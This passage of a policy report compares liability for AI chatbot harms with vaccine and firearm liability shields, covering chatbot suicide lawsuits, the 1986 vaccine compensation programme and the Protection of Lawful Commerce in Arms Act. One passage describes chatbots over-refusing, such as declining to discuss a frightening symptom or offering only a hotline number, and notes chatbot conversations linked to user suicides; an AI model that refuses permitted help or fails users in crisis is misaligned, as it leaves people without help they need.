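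A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. Their argument has some support, since California's highest court held in 2023 that a medical association could sue based on the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy.

The size of the request is the bigger obstacle. California judges may decline to hear unfair competition claims that would require them to settle complex economic policy, and a freeze on five of the world's largest AI developers could well do that. The plaintiffs also have to connect each company's unreleased models to a present violation. A narrower order, such as one requiring certain tests before release, would be easier for a judge to write and supervise, and might be a more realistic goal.

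### Suits and safety changes by date

Companies and legislatures have made several changes since the suits began. The table lists them alongside the suits and gives only documented causes.

| Date | Suits at the time | Safety change | Documented cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue in August | OpenAI announces parental controls and better handling of crises, and releases the controls in September | The company, which cited recent cases of users in crisis |
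| October 2025 | *Garcia* and *Raine* pending | California requires chatbot operators to have a protocol against suicidal content | Statute |
| October–November 2025 | *Garcia* pending | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for users under 18 | The company, which cited news reports and regulators' questions |
| January 2026 | *Garcia* and related cases settle | Character.AI and Google promise further features for users under 18 | The suits |
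| February 2026 | California cases combined | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The company, which cited low use |
| April 2026 | A woman sues over a stalker's use of ChatGPT | OpenAI must keep the man's account suspended | Court order, though OpenAI had already suspended it |
| May 2026 | California cases pending; Joshi sues three days later | OpenAI introduces Trusted Contact | The company |

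Only two rows show a suit as the documented cause. One covers a single ChatGPT account, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge's order to keep it blocked lasted until a hearing on May 6. The other is the *Garcia* settlement, whose terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much it added to what Character.AI had already done.

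The largest change on the list is Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, which came five months after Conway's ruling. The company credited journalists and regulators for the change. This explanation is believable, since the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots that September. But much of what the journalists reported and the regulators asked about came from the suits. Megan Garcia testified to a Senate committee the same month and attached filings from her case to her testimony (Garcia, 2025).

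OpenAI's parental controls are the change most likely to have resulted from a suit, because the company announced them in the month the Raines sued. But publicity about Adam's death would have put pressure on OpenAI even without a suit, and nobody outside the company can separate the two effects. Trusted Contact is harder to link to any one case. It lets adults name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify if automated systems and human reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. That fits the claims over adults' suicides in the California cases, but the feature would not have alerted anyone to Ikner, because it covers only self-harm.

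Companies' explanations for adding a safeguard are poor evidence of whether lawsuits prompted it. Federal evidence rules bar plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies aren't discouraged from making repairs. California has a similar rule, but its highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule doesn't cover strict liability. A company with cases in California therefore has good reason to describe a new safeguard as a routine improvement.

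### Whether the suits improve safety

The first argument in favour of these suits is that plaintiffs can demand internal documents and chat logs. The logs have already had effects beyond the courtroom, as when Florida opened its criminal investigation after obtaining Ikner's. Bot Mutiny reports that a judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases refused in December to keep the shooter's conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. Researchers and rival companies will be able to read how a safeguard performed over thousands of messages, which no developer would have published voluntarily. Settlements stop this disclosure. *Garcia* ended before a trial could make Character.AI's internal records public.

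Publicity is the next step and probably the best-supported one, and even Polinsky and Shavell concede it. In 2025 the lawsuits and news coverage came first, followed by a federal inquiry, Senate testimony and a California statute, and none of this required a verdict. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, counts the public attention among the achievements of its first Character.AI suits.

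Insurers could also push developers to adopt safeguards by requiring them for coverage, but there is no clear example of this yet in the chatbot cases. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. The developer then bears the whole loss, so it still has a strong incentive to prevent harm if it can pay.

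One argument against relying on injury suits to make AI developers safer is that the suits are slow. While the California plaintiffs spent a year getting an approved team of lawyers, OpenAI replaced its models more than once. A slow verdict can still deter developers, but less than a prompt one would.

The suits also reach only harms that leave evidence. A chat log ending in a death is about the clearest evidence a lawyer could have. A user who gets slightly worse medical advice for years has no such record, nor does a hospital hit by a cyberattack written with an unknown model. Developers who set their priorities by the lawsuits would spend heavily on conversations about suicide and too little elsewhere. The attention to suicide is probably deserved, though, and the states' claims about rogue agents show that lawyers can pursue other kinds of harm.

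Refusals can also cause harm, but they rarely lead to lawsuits. If ChatGPT declines to discuss a frightening symptom and the user puts off seeing a doctor, the family has almost no claim. The same is true when someone in distress wants to talk and gets only a hotline number. A developer who fears damages for bad answers but not for refusals will refuse too much, restrained mainly by the risk of losing annoyed customers. Courts could reduce this bias by asking whether a response was reasonable and by not treating every continued conversation as a failure.

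The cheapest response is a disclaimer that a chatbot can be wrong or isn't a therapist. It costs almost nothing and weakens a failure-to-warn claim, but it would hardly have changed what Sewell Setzer did. In the formula, a disclaimer lowers q·D and leaves p(x) nearly unchanged. Design claims are a better incentive because a company can't answer them with a notice alone.

It is unknown whether any of the changes in the table has prevented deaths. OpenAI says that conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in how it counts them can change its figures a great deal. This caution also applies to any figures that show improvement.

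### What the Justice Department could argue

The Justice Department does not appear to have filed anything in the injury suits or the state suits as of November 2026. It has had chances, such as the First Amendment motions in Florida, which are the sort of early legal dispute in which it tends to file statements of interest.

Free speech would be the department's best argument. The Constitution overrides state tort law without action by Congress, so the department would not need a preemption statute, and none exists. It could argue, as FIRE and other free-speech groups do, that damages for a chatbot's answers punish speech, and warn that the same rule would let hostile states sue developers over answers they dislike. If an appeals court accepted the argument in full, q would fall close to zero for most claims about what a chatbot wrote in every state the court covers. In Colorado, the department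 did not take up xAI's related speech claim.

The constitutional theory the department used in Southaven wouldn't help it against families suing for damages under state law, because they aren't enforcing federal law. The national security argument fits the nonprofits' suit much better than the others, because a judge deciding whether to halt five companies' research has to consider the public interest. The department has already told two courts that American AI is vital to defence.

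The department may have stayed out of the other cases for political reasons. Florida and seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general. President Trump's December 2025 order also told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws that protect children, so a brief against the parents of a dead teenager would be awkward. The university shooting would be an easier first case for the department to enter because the user and victims were adults.

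## Childhood vaccines and emergency medicines

The Justice Department has sided with a manufacturer against an injured child before, when it asked the Supreme Court in 2010 to block a Pennsylvania family's lawsuit against a vaccine maker over their daughter's seizures. The family lost in 2011. By then Congress had long since moved most vaccine claims from the ordinary courts to a federal compensation programme. Few American laws that protect an industry from lawsuits include a fund for victims (the gun industry's does not), and this one has existed long enough for its results to be studied.

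### Lawsuits over the pertussis vaccine

The DTP vaccine protected children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The pertussis part was made of whole killed bacteria, which often caused fever and sometimes convulsions, and parents came to blame it for permanent brain damage. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), DTP makers faced only nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

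Prices show the same pressure. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) compares DTP with DT, which is nearly the same vaccine without the pertussis part. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents. By 1986 the price gap made up about 96% of the price of DTP, and the economists treat that gap as the cost of liability. Some of it may instead reflect Lederle's lack of competitors, though the lawsuits had driven its former competitors out of the market.

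Much of this liability was probably for harm the vaccine did not cause. Researchers later found that many children with supposed vaccine brain damage carried a genetic mutation that causes severe epilepsy. According to Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985), two verdicts in 1984 also rested on the theory that national vaccine policy should have been different. Jurors in such cases saw a badly injured child but not the children the vaccine had protected. Whooping cough once killed about 4,000 Americans a year, but only about a dozen a year by the 1980s.

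Vaccines also fit the simple model of deterrence poorly. A vaccinated child is less likely to infect a newborn, but the newborn's family pays the maker nothing for that protection. A company that pays for all the harm it causes but collects only part of the benefit may stop selling a product that society badly needs.

### The 1986 compensation programme

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a no-fault programme, which pays for vaccine injuries whether or not anyone was careless. A tax on each dose funds the programme. Congress first set the tax near the expected liability cost of each vaccine, at $4.56 for DTP (41% of its 1988 price) and 6 cents for DT. Since 1998 the tax has been 75 cents for each disease a dose covers.

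An injured person, or a child's parent, files a petition against the health secretary, not the manufacturer, in the US Court of Federal Claims. They do not have to prove that the vaccine was defective. A special master, an official who hears these cases without a jury, is supposed to decide within 240 days. The Vaccine Injury Table is a federal list that matches each vaccine with known side effects and the time in which they appear. If a listed injury began within the listed time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the secretary proves otherwise. For any other injury, the claimant has to prove that the vaccine caused it.

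Awards cover medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and a family receives $250,000 for a death. The fund also pays the claimant's lawyer, even if a reasonable claim fails, so lawyers have less reason to turn away small or doubtful cases.

The claimant can then accept the judgment, or reject it and sue the manufacturer. The Act makes that suit much harder to win. A company that followed federal labelling rules and warned the doctor is generally protected from failure-to-warn claims. Punitive damages require a breach of federal rules or misconduct such as fraud. The Act also bars claims over side effects that were "unavoidable", a word whose meaning lawyers disputed for two decades.

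Few people take the second route. According to the Department of Justice's 2010 *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, 99.8% of successful claimants had accepted their awards. HRSA (2026), the federal health agency that runs the programme, reports that by August 2026 claimants had won 13,310 of 26,670 decided petitions and received about $5.6 billion. Most claimants are now adults. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counted 1,869 petitions between June 2024 and November 2025, 94% of which involved adults.

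The programme also wastes less money than the courts did. Philipson and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccine makers had spent $7 to $22 on legal and administrative costs for each dollar that reached a victim. Through 2009, the programme paid about $2.3 billion to victims and $140 million to lawyers, not counting the cost of running it.

The tax does very little to replace the deterrent effect of lawsuits. The original rates made riskier kinds of vaccine more expensive, but two companies selling DTP paid the same rate even if one had a safer version. The flat rate that replaced them does not vary with risk, and manufacturers add it to the price. A manufacturer's financial incentive to improve a design therefore depended on whether people could still sue over it.

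### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

Hannah Bruesewitz was about six months old when she received a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992. Her seizures started within a day, and she had more than 100 in the next month. In 1995 her parents filed a petition in a programme with a 240-day deadline for decisions, and they lost in December 2002. In 2005 they sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, and argued that the company should have used a safer design.

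Acting Solicitor General Neal Katyal supported Wyeth on behalf of the Department of Justice. The department argued that a company facing liability for its design had three choices. It could withdraw the vaccine, repeating the crisis that had led to the Act. It could change the vaccine, which required years of study and approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Or it could compensate the victims, which the fund already did. Elena Kagan, who had signed the department's amicus brief on the same question in an earlier case, was by then a justice and took no part in this one.

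The family's side pointed out that Japan had dropped the whole-cell vaccine and adopted a gentler one. The department responded by citing the epidemic that occurred between those two changes. Japan suspended DTP in the mid-1970s after two infants died, though investigators later found that the pertussis component had not caused the deaths. Pertussis vaccination fell to about 10%, and in a 1979 epidemic Japan recorded 13,000 cases and 41 deaths.

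The statute bars claims over "side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. The Court ruled for Wyeth by six votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a company can always avoid a side effect by selling a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient, so no side effect would count as unavoidable if plaintiffs could challenge the design. He concluded that the bar depends only on whether the company made and labelled the vaccine properly, not on its design. He also noted that product liability has three well-known grounds, and the clause mentions only two of them.

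Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought Congress had borrowed the word "unavoidable" from an existing rule of tort law. She read that rule to mean that a side effect is unavoidable only if no feasible design would have prevented it without making the vaccine too costly or less useful. Wyeth would have had to show in each case that no such design existed. Scalia replied that judges could not apply her test because nobody knew how much extra cost or lost protection would be too much.

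Sotomayor's more important objection was about incentives. The Act requires the health secretary to promote safer vaccines, but no federal law requires a company to improve one. The FDA checks whether a vaccine is safe and effective, not whether a better design exists, and it reviews only what companies submit. Most childhood vaccines have just one or two makers, so companies face little competitive pressure to improve them. She wrote that the majority had left "only carrots and no sticks". Scalia replied by listing the government's research programme, mandatory reports of side effects and the FDA's power to revoke a licence. He called her doubts about these tools "probably questionable" and in any case irrelevant to what the statute meant.

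The government's brief probably did not decide the case. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that he gave significant weight to the health department's views, but Scalia's opinion, which rested on the Act's text and structure, would have had a five-justice majority without Breyer. The brief might have mattered more in a closer case, and the department has filed briefs in other cases over drugs and medical devices.

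### What happened to vaccine safety

Ending liability does not always reduce care. Philipson and colleagues argue that if a regulator already requires more care than the threat of damages would produce, removing the threat lowers the price without changing safety. In the report's formula, x stays at the regulator's minimum whatever happens to q. They think the FDA's minimum is high enough for this to be true, because companies seldom run more trials than it requires. Sotomayor's objection still applies, since strict testing rules don't make anyone look for a better vaccine.

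The price evidence fits their argument. Between 1988 and 1995, the price of DTP, excluding the tax, fell 34% after inflation, while the price of DT rose slightly. The safety evidence is much weaker. The economists used the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects reports from makers, doctors and patients. They found 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses for five vaccines introduced before the programme and 9.3 for eight introduced after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

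This comparison can't show what the liability shield did. The reporting system dates only from 1990, so it has no figures from before the Act, and nobody checks whether the vaccine caused the reported event. The economists used the number of children of the right age to estimate how many doses were given. In their table, the newer acellular pertussis vaccine has almost twice DTP's rate of reported events, although they describe it as safer.

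That newer vaccine, DTaP, is the best evidence that designs kept improving. It contains a few purified pieces of the pertussis bacterium instead of the whole cell, and it replaced DTP in the United States during the 1990s, after the Act. But Japan had shown that such a vaccine was practical by 1981, and the American lawsuits peaked soon afterwards. In the 1990s, manufacturers also could not be sure that the Act protected their designs. Georgia's highest court allowed a design claim as late as 2008, and the U.S. Supreme Court settled the question only in 2011. The 1990s are therefore weak evidence of how companies behave when they know that nobody can sue over a design.

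However, DTaP's protection fades sooner. Regulators can weigh that drawback against fewer fevers and convulsions across the whole population, but a jury deciding one child's case is badly placed to do so.

The clearest success for regulators is the withdrawal of RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Its trials had shown slightly more cases of a dangerous bowel blockage among those vaccinated, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the FDA licensed the vaccine in 1998 and made the company promise further studies. After about 1.5 million doses, ten cases of the blockage had been reported. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started its own studies in June 1999 and advised doctors to stop using the vaccine in July. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. The Department of Justice said that lawsuits played no part, and that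 as far as it knew no lawsuit over RotaShield had ever gone forward. Safer replacements arrived in 2006 and 2007, after trials with more than 130,000 participants.

Regulators deserve most of the credit for this, and for removing a mercury-based preservative from childhood vaccines within about three years of 1999. Their methods work best on injuries that are distinctive and appear soon after a dose. These methods also depend on the government's control over sales, since a childhood vaccine that the CDC stops recommending has almost no market. No American agency licenses AI models before release, so the same liability shield for AI developers would not be backed by comparable regulatory control.

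The Act may also have encouraged companies to develop new vaccines. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examines several policies intended to increase the use of existing vaccines, including the 1986 protection from lawsuits. Clinical trials of new vaccines rose about 2.5-fold with these policies. This figure combines the liability shield with measures that raised sales, such as Medicare coverage of flu shots, and it counts trials rather than injuries. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a company freed from lawsuits will stop investing in its products.

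### Emergency medicines and the PREP Act

Congress went further in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. The health secretary can issue a declaration naming vaccines, drugs or devices as countermeasures to a public health threat. Manufacturers and people who administer the products are then immune from nearly all claims under federal and state law, including claims about design, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A declaration covered the H1N1 flu vaccine in 2009, and another has covered Covid-19 products since 2020.

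The Act has its own compensation fund, which gives claimants far less. The fund's figures come from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

| | 1986 programme | PREP Act fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters in a federal court | Health department officials |
| Time to file | Three years from the first symptoms | One year from receiving the product |
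| Claimant's lawyer | The fund pays | The claimant pays |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Suing the maker | Possible afterwards, but not over design | Only for wilful misconduct |
| Successful claims | 13,310 of 26,670 decided (50%) | 149 of 8,004 decided (2%) |

Successful claimants in the 1986 programme have received an average of about $420,000. The PREP Act fund covers medical bills and lost income that nobody else pays, and death benefits for eligible survivors. Of the 149 people found eligible by June 2026, 90 had received money, 45 were waiting, and 14 had no eligible expenses. Many claims failed because they were late or lacked medical records, and some surely involved illnesses that the product had not caused. But a 2% success rate is too low for the fund to adequately replace the courts.

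The case for the immunity is that a company rushing out a vaccine during a pandemic cannot test for very rare side effects, and might refuse to sell it if it were liable for them. However, manufacturers do not pay into the fund, so they pay no more for a more dangerous product, either in court or through the fund. Safety depends on regulators and on the companies' reputations. Regulators acted quickly in April 2021, when they paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare blood clot among roughly seven million doses.

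### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Criticism of the 1986 Act now comes mostly from people who distrust vaccines. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Restoring the Balance Between Children’s Interests and Public Health* that the Act removed the economic incentive that held developers accountable for safety. This claim is broader than Sotomayor's and goes too far, because people can still sue over a contaminated batch and the FDA can still withdraw a licence. In summer 2025, Representative Paul Gosar introduced a bill to end the manufacturers' liability protection. If it passed, companies would again face design claims in markets with only one or two suppliers, as Lederle did in 1984.

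In July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, called the compensation programme broken and promised to fix it. On October 8, 2026, he announced a plan for vaccine injuries. Alvarado (2026) reports in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* that it includes a clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. Better monitoring could detect a problem like RotaShield's sooner. But paying for reports will also raise their number whether or not injuries increase, which would make the figures even harder to compare over time.

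None of these three measures changes who can sue, but changes to the injury table could, because it defines both the fund's coverage and the makers' protection. The secretary can revise the listed injuries by regulation, and adding an injury lets people claim for harm that occurred up to eight years before the change. If a vaccine were removed from the table, new patients would lose access to the fund and the maker would lose that protection, although it is unclear whether a secretary could remove a vaccine without Congress.

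## Firearms

In 2000, the federal government used the threat of lawsuits to get safety promises from the country's largest gun maker. Five years later, Congress gave gun makers a liability shield but set up no fund for victims.

### The city suits and the Smith & Wesson agreement

In the late 1990s, American cities began suing the gun industry over what shootings cost them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) describes two kinds of suit. Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors in 1998, accusing them of causing a "public nuisance" (a wrong against the community as a whole) that burdened its police, fire department and public hospital. New Orleans objected to the guns' design, claiming that manufacturers had failed to adopt technology that would let only the registered owner fire a gun.

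The Clinton administration used these suits to bargain. It threatened to join a class action by public housing authorities, and Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement* describes how the administration's negotiators offered Smith & Wesson's chief executive, Ed Shultz, a way out of "all the lawsuits". Shultz agreed to talk, but only in secret.

Smith & Wesson and federal, state and local governments announced a deal on March 17, 2000. According to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Smith & Wesson agrees to install locks in unprecedented deal*, the company promised external locks on its handguns within 60 days and internal locks within two years. Its new models would not accept magazines of more than 10 rounds, and it would spend 2% of its firearms revenue on "smart" guns that only their owners could fire. In return, the governments agreed to drop their suits against the company and bring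 no new ones. The federal housing department, HUD (2000), said the deal would also change how dealers sold the guns.

The agreement did not last. Hausman reported that it upset the rest of the industry, gun rights groups and gun buyers, many of whom boycotted the company. No other major manufacturer signed. In May 2001 Smith & Wesson's British parent, which had paid about $112 million for the company in 1987, sold it for $15 million plus its debts. NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, reports in an update to *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000) that the Bush administration then abandoned the agreement.

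Some of the promises required little of Smith & Wesson anyway. *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker*, by the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, notes that the company was already supplying trigger locks with all its handguns. The company did add the promised internal locks, and kept them in most of its revolvers for about two decades. But its new owner made gun locks, so the company might have added them without the deal.

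Smith & Wesson lost customers because it had promised the government safer guns, whereas buyers left in the Tylenol and Odwalla cases because they thought a product was dangerous. Reputation is therefore a poor substitute for lawsuits in the gun industry, particularly since the people a criminal shoots are rarely the company's customers.

### What the 2005 Act bars

President George W. Bush signed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in October 2005. It bars suits in any state or federal court against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition for harm from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. It also required judges to dismiss pending suits of this kind "immediately" (*Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*, U.S. Code, 2022).

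Supporters warned that one successful suit could destroy the industry. Opponents replied that only 57 of about 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry. Under the formula, the number of suits matters less than the size of the possible award, and a single city's claim for years of policing and hospital costs could have exceeded the value of most gun companies.

The Act has six exceptions. Three are narrow and cover suits against someone convicted of supplying a gun for a crime, suits for breach of contract or warranty, and enforcement by the US Attorney General. The fourth lets people sue a seller who negligently entrusted a gun to a dangerous buyer or was negligent because they broke a safety statute.

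Most of the argument has been over the other two exceptions. The first allows claims over defects in design or manufacture, unless a deliberate act that was also a crime caused the gun to fire. The second allows a suit when a company knowingly broke a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation led directly enough to the injury. Lawyers call this the predicate exception because the suit rests on an underlying, or predicate, violation.

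Carelessness alone is therefore not enough to sue a manufacturer over a crime. Senator Carl Levin proposed an amendment that would have let suits proceed for recklessness or gross negligence. Earlier versions of the bill included it, but Congress left it out of the final version.

### The Justice Department's defence of the Act

The Justice Department has repeatedly joined injury suits to defend this shield. In August 1999 a white supremacist wounded five people at a Jewish community center in Los Angeles and then killed a postal worker, Joseph Ileto. Ileto's mother and some of the wounded sued Glock and other companies, claiming that they had supplied more guns than the legal market could absorb. An appeals court let the main claims proceed in 2003. After Congress passed the Act, the plaintiffs argued that it was unconstitutional.

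The Department of Justice intervened in *Ileto v. Glock* on whether the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act was constitutional. In 2009, the Ninth Circuit upheld the Act and affirmed a trial judge's dismissal of the claims against Glock. A claim against a Chinese manufacturer survived because the Act protects only federally licensed companies. The department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, signed by Solicitor General Elena Kagan, then urged the Supreme Court not to hear the families' appeal, and the Court declined to hear it.

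The department has done this under presidents of both parties. In federal court, 28 U.S.C. § 2403 lets the government intervene when a party challenges the constitutionality of an Act of Congress. The department's most important recent case was in Pennsylvania's state courts. The state's intermediate appeals court had refused to let the Act block a suit over a boy's death, and several of its judges thought the Act unconstitutional. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed in March 2025. In the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025), the Trump administration asked the US Supreme Court to let the ruling stand.

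According to the brief, the department had entered that case for the "limited purpose" of defending the Act's constitutionality. It protected the gun maker only by defending a statute that Congress had passed, whereas in Southaven it was asking for a power that no statute spelled out.

### Suits over defective guns

The Pennsylvania case shows how narrow the defect exception is. In 2016 a 14-year-old boy found a handgun at a friend's home. He thought it was unloaded, but one round was still in the chamber when he pointed it at 13-year-old J.R. Gustafson and pulled the trigger. The blog post *Gustafson v. Springfield* describes the parents' claim that the gun should have had a device to stop it from firing without its magazine, and a warning that a bullet could remain in the chamber.

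This is a typical design claim, and the missing feature might well have saved J.R. But the boy later pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter in juvenile court, and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the defect exception did not apply. The rule blocks the claim where the safeguard would have mattered most, since such devices are meant to protect people from someone else's mistake.

Plaintiffs do better against gun makers when nobody committed a crime. More than a hundred people, many of them police officers, say SIG Sauer's P320 pistol fired when they had not pulled the trigger. The company denies that this is possible. In 2024 a jury in Georgia awarded one injured owner $2.35 million, and a jury in Philadelphia awarded another $11 million, most of it in punitive damages.

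New Hampshire, where SIG Sauer has its headquarters, responded in May 2025 with a law that bars product liability claims over the absence of an external safety and several other optional features. Most P320s have no external safety, and its absence is central to many of the claims. People can still sue over manufacturing defects, and the law does not affect suits that were already pending. The federal exception only preserves claims that state law provides, so a state can eliminate by statute claims that Congress left in place.

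*Repeal Gun Industry Immunity*, by the gun-control group Everytown Research, says that no gun manufacturer accused of negligence has gone to trial since 2005. That is too broad, given the SIG Sauer trials, but it appears to be true of manufacturers sued over crimes committed with their guns.

### Suits over how companies sell guns

Most of the litigation over gun crimes has been about which statutes count as "applicable" to gun sales. In 2008, a federal appeals court rejected New York City's reliance on a general law against criminal nuisance. The court held that the exception covers laws that expressly regulate guns, laws that courts have already applied to gun sales, and laws that clearly concern gun sales. In *Ileto*, the Ninth Circuit likewise held that California's general nuisance and negligence law did not qualify.

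Lawsuits alleging specific violations of the law fared better. In 2012, a New York appeals court let an injured student sue a manufacturer, a distributor and a dealer after the dealer had sold 87 handguns to a trafficker in a single transaction. The student claimed that the companies had knowingly broken a federal requirement to keep honest sales records.

Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 sued Remington and others over the marketing of the Bushmaster rifle that the gunman used. They claimed that the defendants had violated Connecticut's unfair trade practices law by promoting the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings". In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court held that this general consumer law qualified for an exception to the federal law that shields gun companies from most lawsuits, partly because courts had applied it to gun sales before. The families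 settled for $73 million in 2022.

The settlement probably had little effect on Remington's behaviour, because the company had already gone bankrupt twice and its insurers paid. It may have mattered more to the companies still in business. The families also kept the right to publish Remington's internal documents, unlike the plaintiffs in most of the chatbot settlements. But a marketing claim, like the states' deception claims against OpenAI, may lead companies to change only their advertisements.

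Mexico estimates that traffickers smuggle 200,000 guns a year from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor on a broader theory, that they had aided the dealers who supplied the traffickers. An appeals court let the suit proceed, but on June 5, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico. Justice Kagan, who had defended the Act as Solicitor General, wrote the opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes her view that a manufacturer is not "an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that breaks the law.

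The ruling left room for lawsuits based on state rules. Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch* (2025) explains that Mexico could cite no federal rule requiring gun makers to monitor their dealers, and that some states have started writing such rules. New York's 2021 law lets the state, local governments and injured people sue companies that fail to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent illegal use of their guns. Duke Center for Firearms Law's *New ABA Resolution About Civil Liability for Gun Companies* (2026) counted ten states with similar statutes, and Virginia has since joined them. The same post reports that the American Bar Association called on Congress in February 2026 to repeal the federal Act.

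The industry argues that such laws defeat the purpose of the shield. A federal appeals court upheld New York's, and on June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's challenge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Won’t Hear Gun Industry Challenge to NY Liability Law* (2026). That leaves the law in force without settling whether similar laws elsewhere are valid. Survivors of the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo are among those suing under it, according to Everytown Law's *United States Supreme Court Denies Cert in NSSF v. James*. Three days before the Court's decision, Senator John Cornyn and 15 other Republicans introduced a bill to strengthen the federal shield. A draft, the U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would again require judges to dismiss pending suits that the Act covers.

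### Whether makers should pay for other people's crimes

Lawrence Keane of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade group, says in Bearing Arms' *NSSF Asks SCOTUS to Overturn New York 'Public Nuisance' Law* (2026) that Congress meant to stop suits over the crimes of "remote third parties". The gun in such a case worked as designed, the company sold it legally, and a stranger chose to commit a crime with it. People don't sue a carmaker when a bank robber escapes in one of its cars. Making the company pay would also make hunters and people who keep a gun for protection pay for crimes they had nothing to do with. If gun makers had to cover the full cost of gun crime, that could exceed what they earn, so liability would work as a ban that no legislature had voted for.

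This is a strong argument against making companies pay regardless of fault, but a weaker one against negligence claims, where the company pays only if it skipped a reasonable precaution. Senator Dianne Feinstein objected during the 2005 debate that tort law generally holds negligent companies liable "even if others are liable as well". The formula depends on whether the company can lower p(x) at a reasonable price, and a criminal's guilt does not change that.

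Gun makers seem to have a precaution available, because they can choose their dealers. The federal firearms bureau reported in 2000 that about 1% of dealers accounted for 57% of the crime guns it had traced to active dealers. Some of those shops may simply have sold a lot of guns, so a maker could not treat every trace as proof of wrongdoing, and federal law restricts access to the trace records. Still, a company that kept supplying a shop after learning that it sold guns by the dozen to traffickers would be careless by most people's standards. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act generally protects that company unless it knowingly broke a statute or a state has passed one that covers its conduct. The suits over the Florida State University shooting raise the same question of liability for chatbot companies, but no federal statute settles it for them.

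### What replaced the lawsuits, and what is known about safety

Federal regulation has done little to replace lawsuits as a safety incentive for gunmakers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of toasters and toys, but it has no authority over guns because Congress excluded them in the 1970s. When tests in 2017 showed that some SIG Sauer P320 pistols could fire if dropped, the company offered owners a free upgrade, but no federal agency could have ordered a recall.

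The 2005 law's one safety rule requires licensed dealers to supply a lock or storage device with every handgun they sell. Senator Barbara Boxer proposed an amendment to hold American handguns to the standards that already applied to imported ones, but Congress did not adopt it. A few states, including California, test handguns before allowing their sale.

No published study appears to have compared gun designs or gun injuries before and after 2005 in a way that could isolate the Act's effect on safety. The closest, Gius's *The Impact of the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2024), is about sales. Gius used federal background checks in all 50 states from 1999 to 2016 as a stand-in for gun purchases, adjusting for income, unemployment, the president's party and other factors. He found that the Act raised handgun checks by about 42 per 1,000 people a year and had no significant effect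 on checks for rifles and shotguns.

That estimate is hard to believe. The Act took effect everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected state to compare with. The model also adjusts separately for each year, which should absorb the effect of any nationwide change, including the Act. By his own totals, handgun checks rose by only about 24 per 1,000 people between the two periods, so the Act's estimated effect is larger than the whole increase. His handgun figure also appears to include checks for carry permits, which some states repeat for the same person.

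Even a reliable estimate would measure how many guns companies sold, not how safely they designed or distributed them. More sales could lead to more injuries. Gius suggests the Act may have increased homicides and suicides, but he did not test this.

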